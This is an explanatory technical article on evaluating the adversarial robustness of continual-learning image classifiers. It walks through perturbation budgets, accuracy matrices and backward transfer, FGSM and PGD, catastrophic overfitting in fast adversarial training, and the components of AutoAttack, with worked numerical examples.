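# Measuring the adversarial robustness of continual learners with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

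## What does robustness mean for a model that learns tasks one after another?

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to classify inputs correctly even when someone has altered them to make it fail. Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data from earlier ones. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, as *SHIELD* (2025), a paper on defending continual learners, points out. Studying them together means asking, for example, whether an image classifier that resists attacks on the first set of images it learned still resists them after learning nine more sets. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran experiments of this kind in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* and found that robustness gained on earlier data usually disappears quickly as the weights change for new tasks.

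### The attacker and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered within a set limit so that the model misclassifies it. The limit is part of the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sorts these assumptions into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Here the attacker has the simplest goal, which is to make the model predict any wrong label.

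Suppose a classifier assigns an image x to its correct class c. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines a second image z as an adversarial example for x if z is a valid image within a distance ε of x and the classifier's highest score at z goes to a class other than c. The number ε, called the perturbation budget, limits the attacker's capabilities. Most work on images measures the distance with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so papers usually give the budget as a fraction of 255. At ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 100 can end up anywhere between 92 and 108. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once, each in whichever direction does the most damage.

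The usual budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, sets ε to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and to 4/255 for the larger ImageNet photographs, because changes of this size should not change the true label. Continual learners are often tested with smaller budgets. Ru and colleagues set ε to 2/255 when they ran AutoAttack, the strongest of their three attacks, on CIFAR-100 images. They explain that at the usual budgets every method they tried, including their own, lost much of its robustness on a task after learning only two or three more, which left nothing to compare. That is a fair reason, but their robust accuracies cannot be compared with the leaderboard's CIFAR-100 figures, which use a budget four times as large.

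The attacker is white-box, meaning they know the architecture, the weights and the details of any defence. They can therefore compute how a small change to each pixel would change the model's loss. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a designer should never count on the method staying secret. They concede that an attacker confined to a small ℓ∞ budget is a poor match for real threats, but argue that a model that fails against this attacker will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

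### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robustness here means the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute this share exactly for a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no efficient general method is known. Random testing is not a substitute, because it can miss rare failures that an attacker would search for. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, which a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing.

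So papers run an attack and count the survivors. FGSM takes one step along the gradient, PGD takes many smaller ones, and AutoAttack combines several different searches. Robust accuracy, in the sense that papers report it, is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a named attack at a named budget. The two outcomes of an attack carry different weight. A success settles the matter for that image, because the adversarial example exists and anyone can check it. A failure shows only that this search, with these settings, found nothing. Some images among the survivors may have adversarial examples that a better search would reach, and the reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one. A badly chosen step size or too few steps can leave the bound very loose. (Certification methods work from the other side and prove a lower bound.)

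Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, is a second upper limit on true robust accuracy, because the attack budget always includes the unaltered image. If a table shows a model doing better under attack than without one, the attack or the measurement contains an error.

### Forgetting and the three settings

When a neural network trains on a new task, its weights move away from the values that suited the old one, and its accuracy on the old task can collapse. This is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) stresses that limited network capacity is not the cause, because the same network learns both tasks if their examples are mixed together. The most common remedy, a replay buffer, therefore stores a small number of earlier examples and mixes them into later training. Other methods store no examples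 and instead restrict how far, or in which directions, the weights may move.

The problem's difficulty depends heavily on what the model must answer at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) separates three settings, with Split MNIST as the running example. In Split MNIST, the ten handwritten digits arrive as five tasks of two digits each.

- In the task-incremental setting the model is told which task an image belongs to. It only has to decide, say, between 0 and 1, and it can keep a separate head (output layer) for each task.
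- In the domain-incremental setting nobody names the task, but every task has the same possible answers, such as "even" or "odd". All tasks share one head.
- In the class-incremental setting the model must choose among all the digits it has seen, without being told the task. It has to tell a 1 from a 2 although it never saw the two side by side in training.

Their experiments on clean images show how much the setting matters. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and tested several methods, including elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. EWC reached 76.3% accuracy in the task-incremental setting, 21.7% in the domain-incremental setting and 8.2% in the class-incremental setting. Ordinary replay with 100 stored images per class reached 76.4%, 39.0% and 37.6%. EWC therefore matched replay in the task-incremental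 setting, but in the class-incremental setting it barely improved on plain sequential training, which reached 7.7%.

Robust accuracy depends on these differences as well as on the attack. Ru and colleagues give each of their CIFAR-100 tasks its own classifier, which makes the setting task-incremental, with ten possible answers per image. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, study the class-incremental setting, with and without a replay buffer. In that setting, the attacker has more wrong answers to aim for, and their number grows with every task.

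### The accuracy matrix and its two summaries

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced the way of recording accuracy that most later papers use. After the model learns each task, they test it on every task and record the results in a matrix R, where R(T,t) is the accuracy on task t after the model has learned task T. Each column shows how accuracy on one task changes as the model learns later tasks.

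They compute two summaries from the matrix once the model has learned the last task, T. The first is average accuracy, the mean of the bottom row:

average accuracy = (R(T,1) + R(T,2) + … + R(T,T)) / T

The second is backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between learning each one and the end of training:

backward transfer = ((R(T,1) − R(1,1)) + … + (R(T,T−1) − R(T−1,T−1))) / (T − 1)

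The sum stops at T − 1 because no later task can affect performance on the last one. A negative value means forgetting, while a positive value, which is rare, means that learning later tasks improved performance on earlier ones.

Nothing in these formulas requires clean images. Ru and colleagues compute both summaries on the ordinary test data, then perturb the test data with an attack and compute them again. The first summary then becomes average robust accuracy, and the second measures the forgetting of robustness. Take an invented learner with three tasks, and suppose that the same attack, at the same budget, gives these robust accuracies in per cent:

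| After learning | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 50 | | |
| Task 2 | 40 | 52 | |
| Task 3 | 20 | 35 | 51 |

Average robust accuracy is (20 + 35 + 51) / 3 = 35.3. Robust accuracy has fallen by 30 points on task 1 and 17 points on task 2 since the model learned each task, so backward transfer is (−30 − 17) / 2 = −23.5. Some papers, including one by Ru and colleagues, report accuracy as a percentage but backward transfer as a fraction, which would make this −0.235.

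Neither number is enough alone. A second learner that scored 36 on its first task and 35 on each of the others, and lost nothing afterwards, would have the same average of 35.3 but a backward transfer of zero. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato break ties in average accuracy by backward transfer, so they would prefer the second learner. Someone who mostly cares about the newest task might prefer the first, which is much better at gaining robustness but worse at keeping it. Backward transfer alone is an even worse guide, because a model with no defence, which an attack reduces to 0% on every task from the start, has no robustness to lose and also scores zero. Neither formula uses the 40 in the middle row, so only the full matrix shows that the first learner's loss on task 1 sped up, from 10 points during the second task to 20 during the third.

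Each entry in the matrix is an upper bound on the true value (see the previous section), so average robust accuracy is an upper bound too. Backward transfer subtracts one upper bound from another, so it can be too high or too low. Suppose the attack worked badly on the model after task 1, and the true value there was 30 instead of 50. Backward transfer would then be −13.5, and the reported −23.5 would exaggerate the forgetting. If instead the attack worked badly at the end, and the true final value for task 1 was 5 instead of 20, backward transfer would be −31, and the reported figure would understate the forgetting.

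### Clean accuracy can stay while robustness goes

A method that prevents ordinary forgetting does not necessarily preserve robustness. Ru and colleagues paired gradient projection memory (GPM) with a defence and trained it on ten tasks made from MNIST digits with scrambled pixels. At the end, its average clean accuracy was 97.2% with a backward transfer of −0.01, so it had forgotten almost nothing. But under AutoAttack at ε = 20/255, its average robust accuracy was 70.4% and its backward transfer was −0.11.

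The way GPM works suggests why. It allows only weight changes that leave each layer's response to earlier images roughly the same, which preserves the predictions on those images and therefore clean accuracy. But an attacker searches the space around those images, where predictions depend on how steeply the model's output changes as the pixels change, and GPM does not constrain that slope. Double gradient projection, proposed by Ru and colleagues, adds a second constraint that keeps the slope roughly fixed too. On the same tasks it reached 81.6% under AutoAttack, with a backward transfer of −0.01. The extra constraint may lower clean accuracy, since it leaves new tasks less freedom to change the weights. On CIFAR-100, double gradient projection had a clean accuracy of 48.0%, against 53.7% for GPM.

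Cho and colleagues describe another mechanism, specific to adversarial training in the class-incremental setting. In adversarial training, the model trains on adversarial examples generated during training. An attack on an image from the new task often succeeds by raising the logit (the raw score) of an old class. Training then pushes that logit down, and the model gets worse at recognising the old class. Defending against attacks on new images this way therefore causes more forgetting than ordinary training would.

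A model can gain robust accuracy without losing clean accuracy. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) compares average clean and robust accuracy under two PGD-based evaluations. In most cases, the proposed additions raised robustness while clean performance held steady or improved. Little can be said in general about how the two accuracies relate, except that they have to be measured separately.

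### New tasks or new attacks

A related line of work uses almost the same vocabulary for a different problem, in which the images and classes stay the same and new attacks arrive in sequence. *Defense without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024) proposes a method for this problem called AIR. Zhou and Hua liken the problem to the domain-incremental setting, because every attack leaves the set of possible answers unchanged. In one experiment, they adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 classifier first against PGD and then against FGSM. It ended with 60.2% accuracy under FGSM but only 17.1% under PGD, while a model trained on both attacks together kept 42.6% under PGD. AIR raised accuracy under PGD to 43.0%.

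Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, consider a company that has already deployed a defended model when someone publishes a new kind of attack. They first trained a CIFAR-10 model against ℓ2 attacks, which limit the overall size of the change to an image instead of the change per pixel, and then fine-tuned it on StAdv, an attack that distorts the image spatially. Accuracy under StAdv rose from 2.1% to 54.5%, while accuracy under the ℓ2 attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. With a penalty in both stages on how far an attack can move the logits, ℓ2 accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. When they next trained the unpenalised model against an ℓ∞ attack, its ℓ2 accuracy returned to 70.5%, but its StAdv accuracy dropped to 11.2%. Evidently, training against one attack can restore resistance to a similar one.

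This is real forgetting of robustness, and one could record it in a matrix of the same shape. The columns would then stand for different attacks on one set of test images, whereas the columns above stand for different tasks under one attack. Because every attack is run on the same images, Dai and colleagues can report union accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all the attacks. This measure has no counterpart for a sequence of tasks, since each image belongs to one task. From here on, the subject is a sequence of tasks under a fixed attack. The literature sometimes conflates the two settings. For example, *SHIELD* places AIR beside GPM in its review of earlier work and describes AIR as effective only on short task sequences, although the "tasks" in AIR's sequences are attacks.

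## How do FGSM and PGD find an adversarial example?

Both attacks follow the gradient of the model's loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the correct label. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, but the attacks keep the weights fixed and change the pixels to raise it. The gradient with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, how steeply the loss rises as that value increases, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of these slopes. FGSM uses the gradient once, while PGD changes the image in small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

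### One signed step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. If that is right, one step in a well-chosen direction should be enough to fool them:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss.

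For a linear model, ignoring the size of each slope and using only its sign is the best possible choice. Take a model with two inputs and weights (3, −1). Its output is a margin, which is positive when the model is right. Suppose the margin is 0.5 for this example. Changing the inputs by d₁ and d₂ changes the margin by 3d₁ − d₂. The two terms do not interact, so the attacker lowers the margin most by pushing each input to its limit, with d₁ = −ε and d₂ = +ε. This lowers the margin by 4ε.

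With a budget of 0.1, the margin falls by 0.4, to 0.1, and the attack fails. No other change within the budget lowers the margin more, so in this case the failure proves that no adversarial example exists within that budget. With a budget of 0.15, the margin falls by 0.6, to −0.1, and the attack succeeds. The margin reaches zero at a budget of 0.125. Moving the inputs in proportion to the weights would lower the margin less. At a budget of 0.1, the second input would move by only 0.033, and the margin would fall by 0.33 instead of 0.4.

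In general, the margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An image has thousands of inputs, so many tiny changes add up to a large change in the margin. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier, a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The attack also worked on nonlinear models. At the same ε, a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

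### When the loss curves

The gradient gives the slope of a neural network's loss only at the point where the attacker computes it, and the slope may change further away. Suppose the attacker can change a single input by δ, with a budget of 0.2. The loss is L(δ) = δ − 5δ², and the model misclassifies the input when L exceeds 0.04. At δ = 0 the slope is 1, so FGSM moves to δ = 0.2. There L = 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the attack fails.

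Adversarial examples do exist in this case. The loss exceeds 0.04 everywhere between about δ = 0.055 and δ = 0.145, and FGSM has jumped over the whole region. PGD, started at zero with steps of 0.05, does not:

| Steps taken | δ | Loss | Slope (1 − 10δ) | Misclassified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | Yes |

The slope is zero at 0.1, so PGD stops there. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 would have landed on the same point and succeeded. Doubling the budget makes FGSM fail in this example, even though it gives the attacker more options.

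### PGD step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a general optimisation method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack on image classifiers. (They call it descent because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) It works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
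2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by the step size α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back onto the budget: return any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and keep all values within the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

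Suppose a pixel has an original value of 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the random start puts the pixel at 105 and the slope stays positive, it moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the slope then turns negative, the pixel moves to 106. The projection limits the distance from the original image, so extra steps can't move the pixel further than the budget allows. PGD with a single step of size ε from the unaltered image is the same as FGSM.

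A PGD attack therefore has four separate settings:

- The perturbation budget ε belongs to the threat model, so changing it changes what the test measures.
- The step size α is the distance each pixel value moves in one step. If it is too large, the attack overshoots. With a step size of 0.2, PGD on the curved loss above would jump between 0 and 0.2 forever.
- The step count limits how far the attack can travel. Three steps of 2/255 move a pixel value by at most 6/255, so an attack that starts from the original image cannot reach the edge of an 8/255 budget.
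- Restarts repeat the whole run from new random points. The attack counts as successful on an image if any of the runs succeeds.

The last three settings only decide how thoroughly the attack searches, but they can change the measured accuracy by several points. Mądry and colleagues attacked a robust MNIST model at ε = 0.3. A single run left 93.2% accuracy with 40 steps and 91.8% with 100. With 20 restarts, accuracy fell to 90.4% and 89.3%, respectively. A label such as "PGD-20" gives the step count but leaves out the other settings.

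Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find points with much higher loss. Later results have weakened this conjecture. Croce and Hein found that a version of PGD with momentum tended to level off at a lower loss than their own attack reached, whatever the step size. PGD can also fall into cycles, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses this behavior to stop early and save computation.

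### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training needs a new attack on every batch of training images, so it takes much less computation with a one-step attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit network on FGSM examples, and its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they used the same attack for training and testing, and Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained with FGSM at large perturbation budgets had no robustness to PGD.

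Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that small details of the training attack decide the outcome. They trained CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255 and tested them with a strong PGD attack (50 steps of 2/255, with 10 restarts):

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| FGSM from a random start, step size 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
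| FGSM from a random start, step size 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM from a random start, step size 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46 | 50.69 |

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. During training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero while the model stays robust to FGSM. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the collapse, and the model with the best clean accuracy in the table is one of the two that collapsed. Wong and colleagues suspect the cause is a lack of variety in the training examples. FGSM from the original image changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, and a step of 16/255 from a random start also pushes pixel values to the edge of the budget, so the model never trains on smaller changes. When they ran PGD on a collapsed model, the changes it found did tend to lie further inside the budget.

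Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found the same pattern by attacking a collapsed model with FGSM at many budgets. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. The loss of this real network curves as it did in the toy example, with adversarial examples lying between the original image and the point where FGSM lands. FGSM therefore fails another basic test from Carlini and colleagues, that a larger budget should never make an attack less successful.

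Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 model with FGSM at 8/255 and saw accuracy under 10-step PGD collapse from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). In a repeat with more frequent checkpoints, most of the fall took place within 100 batches, with PGD accuracy dropping from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the cosine similarity between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to zero, so the FGSM direction was no longer aligned with the one in which PGD found adversarial examples. Pan describes the end state as gradient masking, where gradients mislead an attack although adversarial examples exist. A weak PGD attack with three steps of 2/255 was also misled, and put the collapsed model's robust accuracy at 86%.

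The reason training does not correct itself is less settled. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust. Along the straight line between the two, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by about 70% or more. The training loss therefore did almost nothing to push the weights back. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular prediction. In their account, FGSM perturbations come to carry a pattern specific to the correct class, and the model learns to rely on it. This would explain why a collapsed model sometimes classifies FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. The two accounts are compatible, since the first concerns the weights and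 the second concerns what the model learns from the images.

Zhao and colleagues also give FGSM and PGD results for the same training run, in which they used FGSM with a random start on CIFAR-10:

| Checkpoint | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under PGD-10 | 54.69 | 34.31 | 26.01 | 17.85 |
| End of training | 80.80 | 76.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Someone who looked only at clean and FGSM accuracy would choose the final model, even though it has no robustness. The random start that fixed the models of Wong and colleagues did not help here, perhaps because the perturbation budget was larger. Zhao and colleagues use 16/255 in the accompanying experiments.

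One-step training can still be useful. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast training methods under one protocol on CIFAR-10. Of these, LIET had the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD. It reached 56.7%, compared with 55.1% for PGD training with averaged weights, and took well under half the time. Even plain FGSM training reached 43.0%. But the protocol averages the weights and keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, so a collapse later in training may not affect the results. Wong and colleagues used a simpler safeguard. They ran a 5-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. This raised their first model's accuracy under the full PGD test from 0% to 38.9%, but lowered its clean accuracy by 14 points.

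A continual learner that trains with FGSM could collapse during any task. If it collapses during the third of five tasks, its robust accuracy on the first two would probably drop to near zero when tested with PGD. Backward transfer would count this drop as forgetting, even though the training attack caused it and not the new data. Tested with FGSM, the same learner could appear to have kept its robustness or even improved it. A method that only prevented the collapse would therefore seem to reduce forgetting under PGD but bring no improvement under FGSM. The experiment by Zhou and Hua described earlier, in which a model trained against PGD and then FGSM ended up far weaker under PGD, is similarly ambiguous because either forgetting or overfitting to FGSM could explain the result.

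### The order in which the results should fall

With the same norm and ε, a well-run PGD attack should leave accuracy no higher than FGSM does. PGD searches the same region but recomputes the gradient at each step, and with the right settings it can reproduce the FGSM step. Mądry and colleagues report this order for their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20.

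The rule applies to the total but can fail on single images, since FGSM may find an adversarial example that a particular PGD run misses. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it. The combined accuracy then cannot exceed the accuracy under any one attack.

If accuracy under PGD is clearly higher than under FGSM, something is wrong. The budgets may differ, the step size may be too large, or the code may contain an error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats this result as a sign of masked gradients, with the iterative attack probably stuck at a local optimum. Carlini and colleagues suggest looking for the cause by plotting the attack's success rate against the number of steps, and then the loss for a single image. If the loss fails to improve at more than a few steps, a smaller step size may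 help.

SABRE, a defence published at a leading security conference in 2024, had a higher reported accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. On a speech dataset, its reported accuracy was 83.6% without an attack, 91.2% under FGSM and 95.7% under 20-step PGD, so it rose as the attack grew stronger. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the problem to the evaluation code, which replaced the useful gradient of one processing stage with a crude approximation. After he changed one line, SABRE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell to 0%.

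The expected order is much weaker evidence than a reversal. The collapsed model of Zhao and colleagues scores 76.6% under FGSM and 0% under PGD, which is the expected order, but its FGSM score is worthless as a measure of robustness. PGD can also overestimate robustness without any reversal. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) examines four defences in which one term of the loss dominates the gradient and steers the attack in a poor direction. Earlier evaluations had overestimated the robustness of all four, but comparing FGSM with PGD gave no clear sign of masked gradients in any of them.

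## What does AutoAttack do that PGD does not?

PGD's user has to choose a step size, and the attack normally follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein showed that both can make a model look far more robust than it is. Their alternative, AutoAttack, runs a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of them also replaces the cross-entropy loss. The third searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth works without gradients.

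### A step size that adjusts itself

No single PGD step size is strongest against every model. Croce and Hein ran 100-step PGD with five restarts on dozens of published defences, using step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. On a CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang, the largest step was stronger than the smallest, leaving 55.0% accuracy compared with 61.9%. On a model by Shafahi and colleagues, the smallest step was stronger, leaving 44.5% accuracy compared with 48.8% for the largest.

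Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), leaves the user only one choice, the number of steps. With an ℓ∞ budget it works like this:

1. Start at a random point within the budget, with a step size of 2ε. A pixel value can then cross its whole allowed range in one step.
2. Take an ordinary PGD step, including the projection, from the current point x. Call the result z.
3. Add momentum. The next point is x + 0.75(z − x) + 0.25(x − w), projected again, where w is the point before x.
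4. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
5. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not improved since.
6. After halving the step size, continue from the best point on record.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each interval after that is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, the step size drops from 2ε to ε. If the step size halves at every checkpoint, it reaches ε/64 after step 93. The early steps can therefore move across the whole perturbation budget, while the later ones refine the best point found.

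Momentum helps because the early steps are so large. Take the curved loss from the previous section, L(δ) = δ − 5δ², where the budget is 0.2 and the model misclassifies the input when the loss exceeds 0.04. Auto-PGD begins with a step size of 0.4. Without momentum, it would bounce between −0.2 and 0.2 until the first checkpoint. With momentum, and starting from zero, it succeeds on the third step:

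| Steps taken | δ | Loss | Slope (1 − 10δ) | Misclassified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −1 | No |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.0625 | 1.5 | No |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.0469 | 0.25 | Yes |

On real models the improvement is consistent but usually small. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (the three step sizes above, with and without momentum) on 43 models, using the cross-entropy loss for all of them. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00%, against 54.84% for the PGD version that most often did best. It lost mainly on models where PGD worked best with a step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein think that the defences in these models distort the loss so much that PGD with huge steps succeeds as a kind of random search.

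### When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

The cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the image is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, where the correct class has weight −(1 − p) and each wrong class is weighted by its own probability. When the model is almost certain of the correct class, all these weights are close to zero.

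PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm in itself. But computers store numbers with limited precision and round a small enough gradient to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not change the pixel.

Large logits alone can make the loss gradient vanish, because they push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Multiplying every logit by 100 can have this effect, yet it leaves the order of the classes unchanged for every possible image, so clean accuracy and true robustness stay the same.

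Croce and Hein tested how the scale of the logits affects PGD on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and attacked each version with 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 (almost 8/255). With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work far better, although the model's decisions were the same in all four versions.

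The original model had a clean accuracy of 81.3% on the full test set. PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced this to 78.9% with each of the three step sizes Croce and Hein used. Auto-PGD with the same loss also reduced it to 78.9%, since a better step size does not help when the gradient is zero. The complete AutoAttack reduced it to 40.2%.

The cross-entropy loss has another weakness, which appears even when the gradient is usable. It depends only on the probability of the correct class, while a misclassification also requires some wrong class to overtake it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with two altered versions of the same image, both within a budget of 8/255:

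| Altered image | Probability of correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Cross-entropy loss | Misclassified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30.3% | 20.2% | 1.196 | No |
| Second | 34.7% | 57.5% | 1.057 | Yes |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy prefers the first image, where the lost probability is spread over many wrong classes and none of them wins.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

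An older alternative, the CW loss of Carlini and Wagner, is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. It is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image, which removes the second weakness. But it still grows and shrinks with the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore divided this difference by another difference between logits. They call the result the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

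DLR = −(correct logit − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

DLR lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive when a wrong class has the largest logit. Because DLR is a ratio of two logit differences, adding a constant to every logit or multiplying every logit by the same positive constant doesn't change it.

A targeted version steers the attack towards one chosen wrong class:

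targeted DLR = −(correct logit − target logit) / (highest logit − average of the third- and fourth-highest logits)

Suppose a model has four classes with logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. DLR is −(4 − 2) / (4 − 1) = −0.667. If the second class is the target, targeted DLR is −(4 − 2) / (4 − 0.5) = −0.571. Rescaling the logits changes the other losses but neither version of DLR:

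| Logits | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 1.364 | −0.02 | −0.667 | −0.571 |
| 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.185 | −2 | −0.667 | −0.571 |
| 400, 200, 100, 0 | 0 | −200 | −0.667 | −0.571 |

The zero in the last row is a rounded value. The true loss is about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number that ordinary single-precision arithmetic can store. Because DLR is the same function of the image at every scale, its gradient with respect to the pixels is the same as well. (DLR needs at least three classes and the targeted version needs four, more than some task-incremental heads have.)

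Changing the loss made more difference than changing the step size. On the 43 models above, replacing cross-entropy with untargeted DLR lowered the average accuracy under Auto-PGD from 54.00% to 48.53%. The CW loss did almost as well on average, at 49.46%, but Croce and Hein found models on which it left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did. It never beat DLR by more than 5 points.

### Four attacks in sequence

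The standard version of AutoAttack runs these attacks in order:

- **APGD-CE** is a single 100-step run of Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Any wrong class counts as a success.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR**, or APGD-T, consists of nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at a different wrong class. The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, but on CIFAR-100 they are only 9 of 99.
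- **Targeted FAB**, or FAB-T, also makes nine runs of 100 steps. FAB stands for Fast Adaptive Boundary. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as if it were flat, moves towards that boundary, and pulls the result back towards the original image. It looks for the smallest change that works, which counts as a success only if it fits within ε.
- **Square Attack** makes up to 5,000 queries to the model and uses only the scores that come back. It changes a random square patch of the image and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares get smaller over time. According to *Square Attack*, the 2020 paper that introduced the method, random search of this type differs from merely sampling points within the budget, because it is iterative.

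Images that the model misclassifies without any attack count as failures. APGD-CE runs on the rest, and each later attack runs only on the images that all earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

A model by Xiao and colleagues shows the benefit of combining such different searches. Its output is discontinuous, so its gradients are a poor guide to how the output changes nearby. FAB-T found no adversarial examples, leaving accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%. APGD-T reduced it to 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and all four attacks together to 18.50%. Even 18.50% was far too high an estimate of the model's robustness. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

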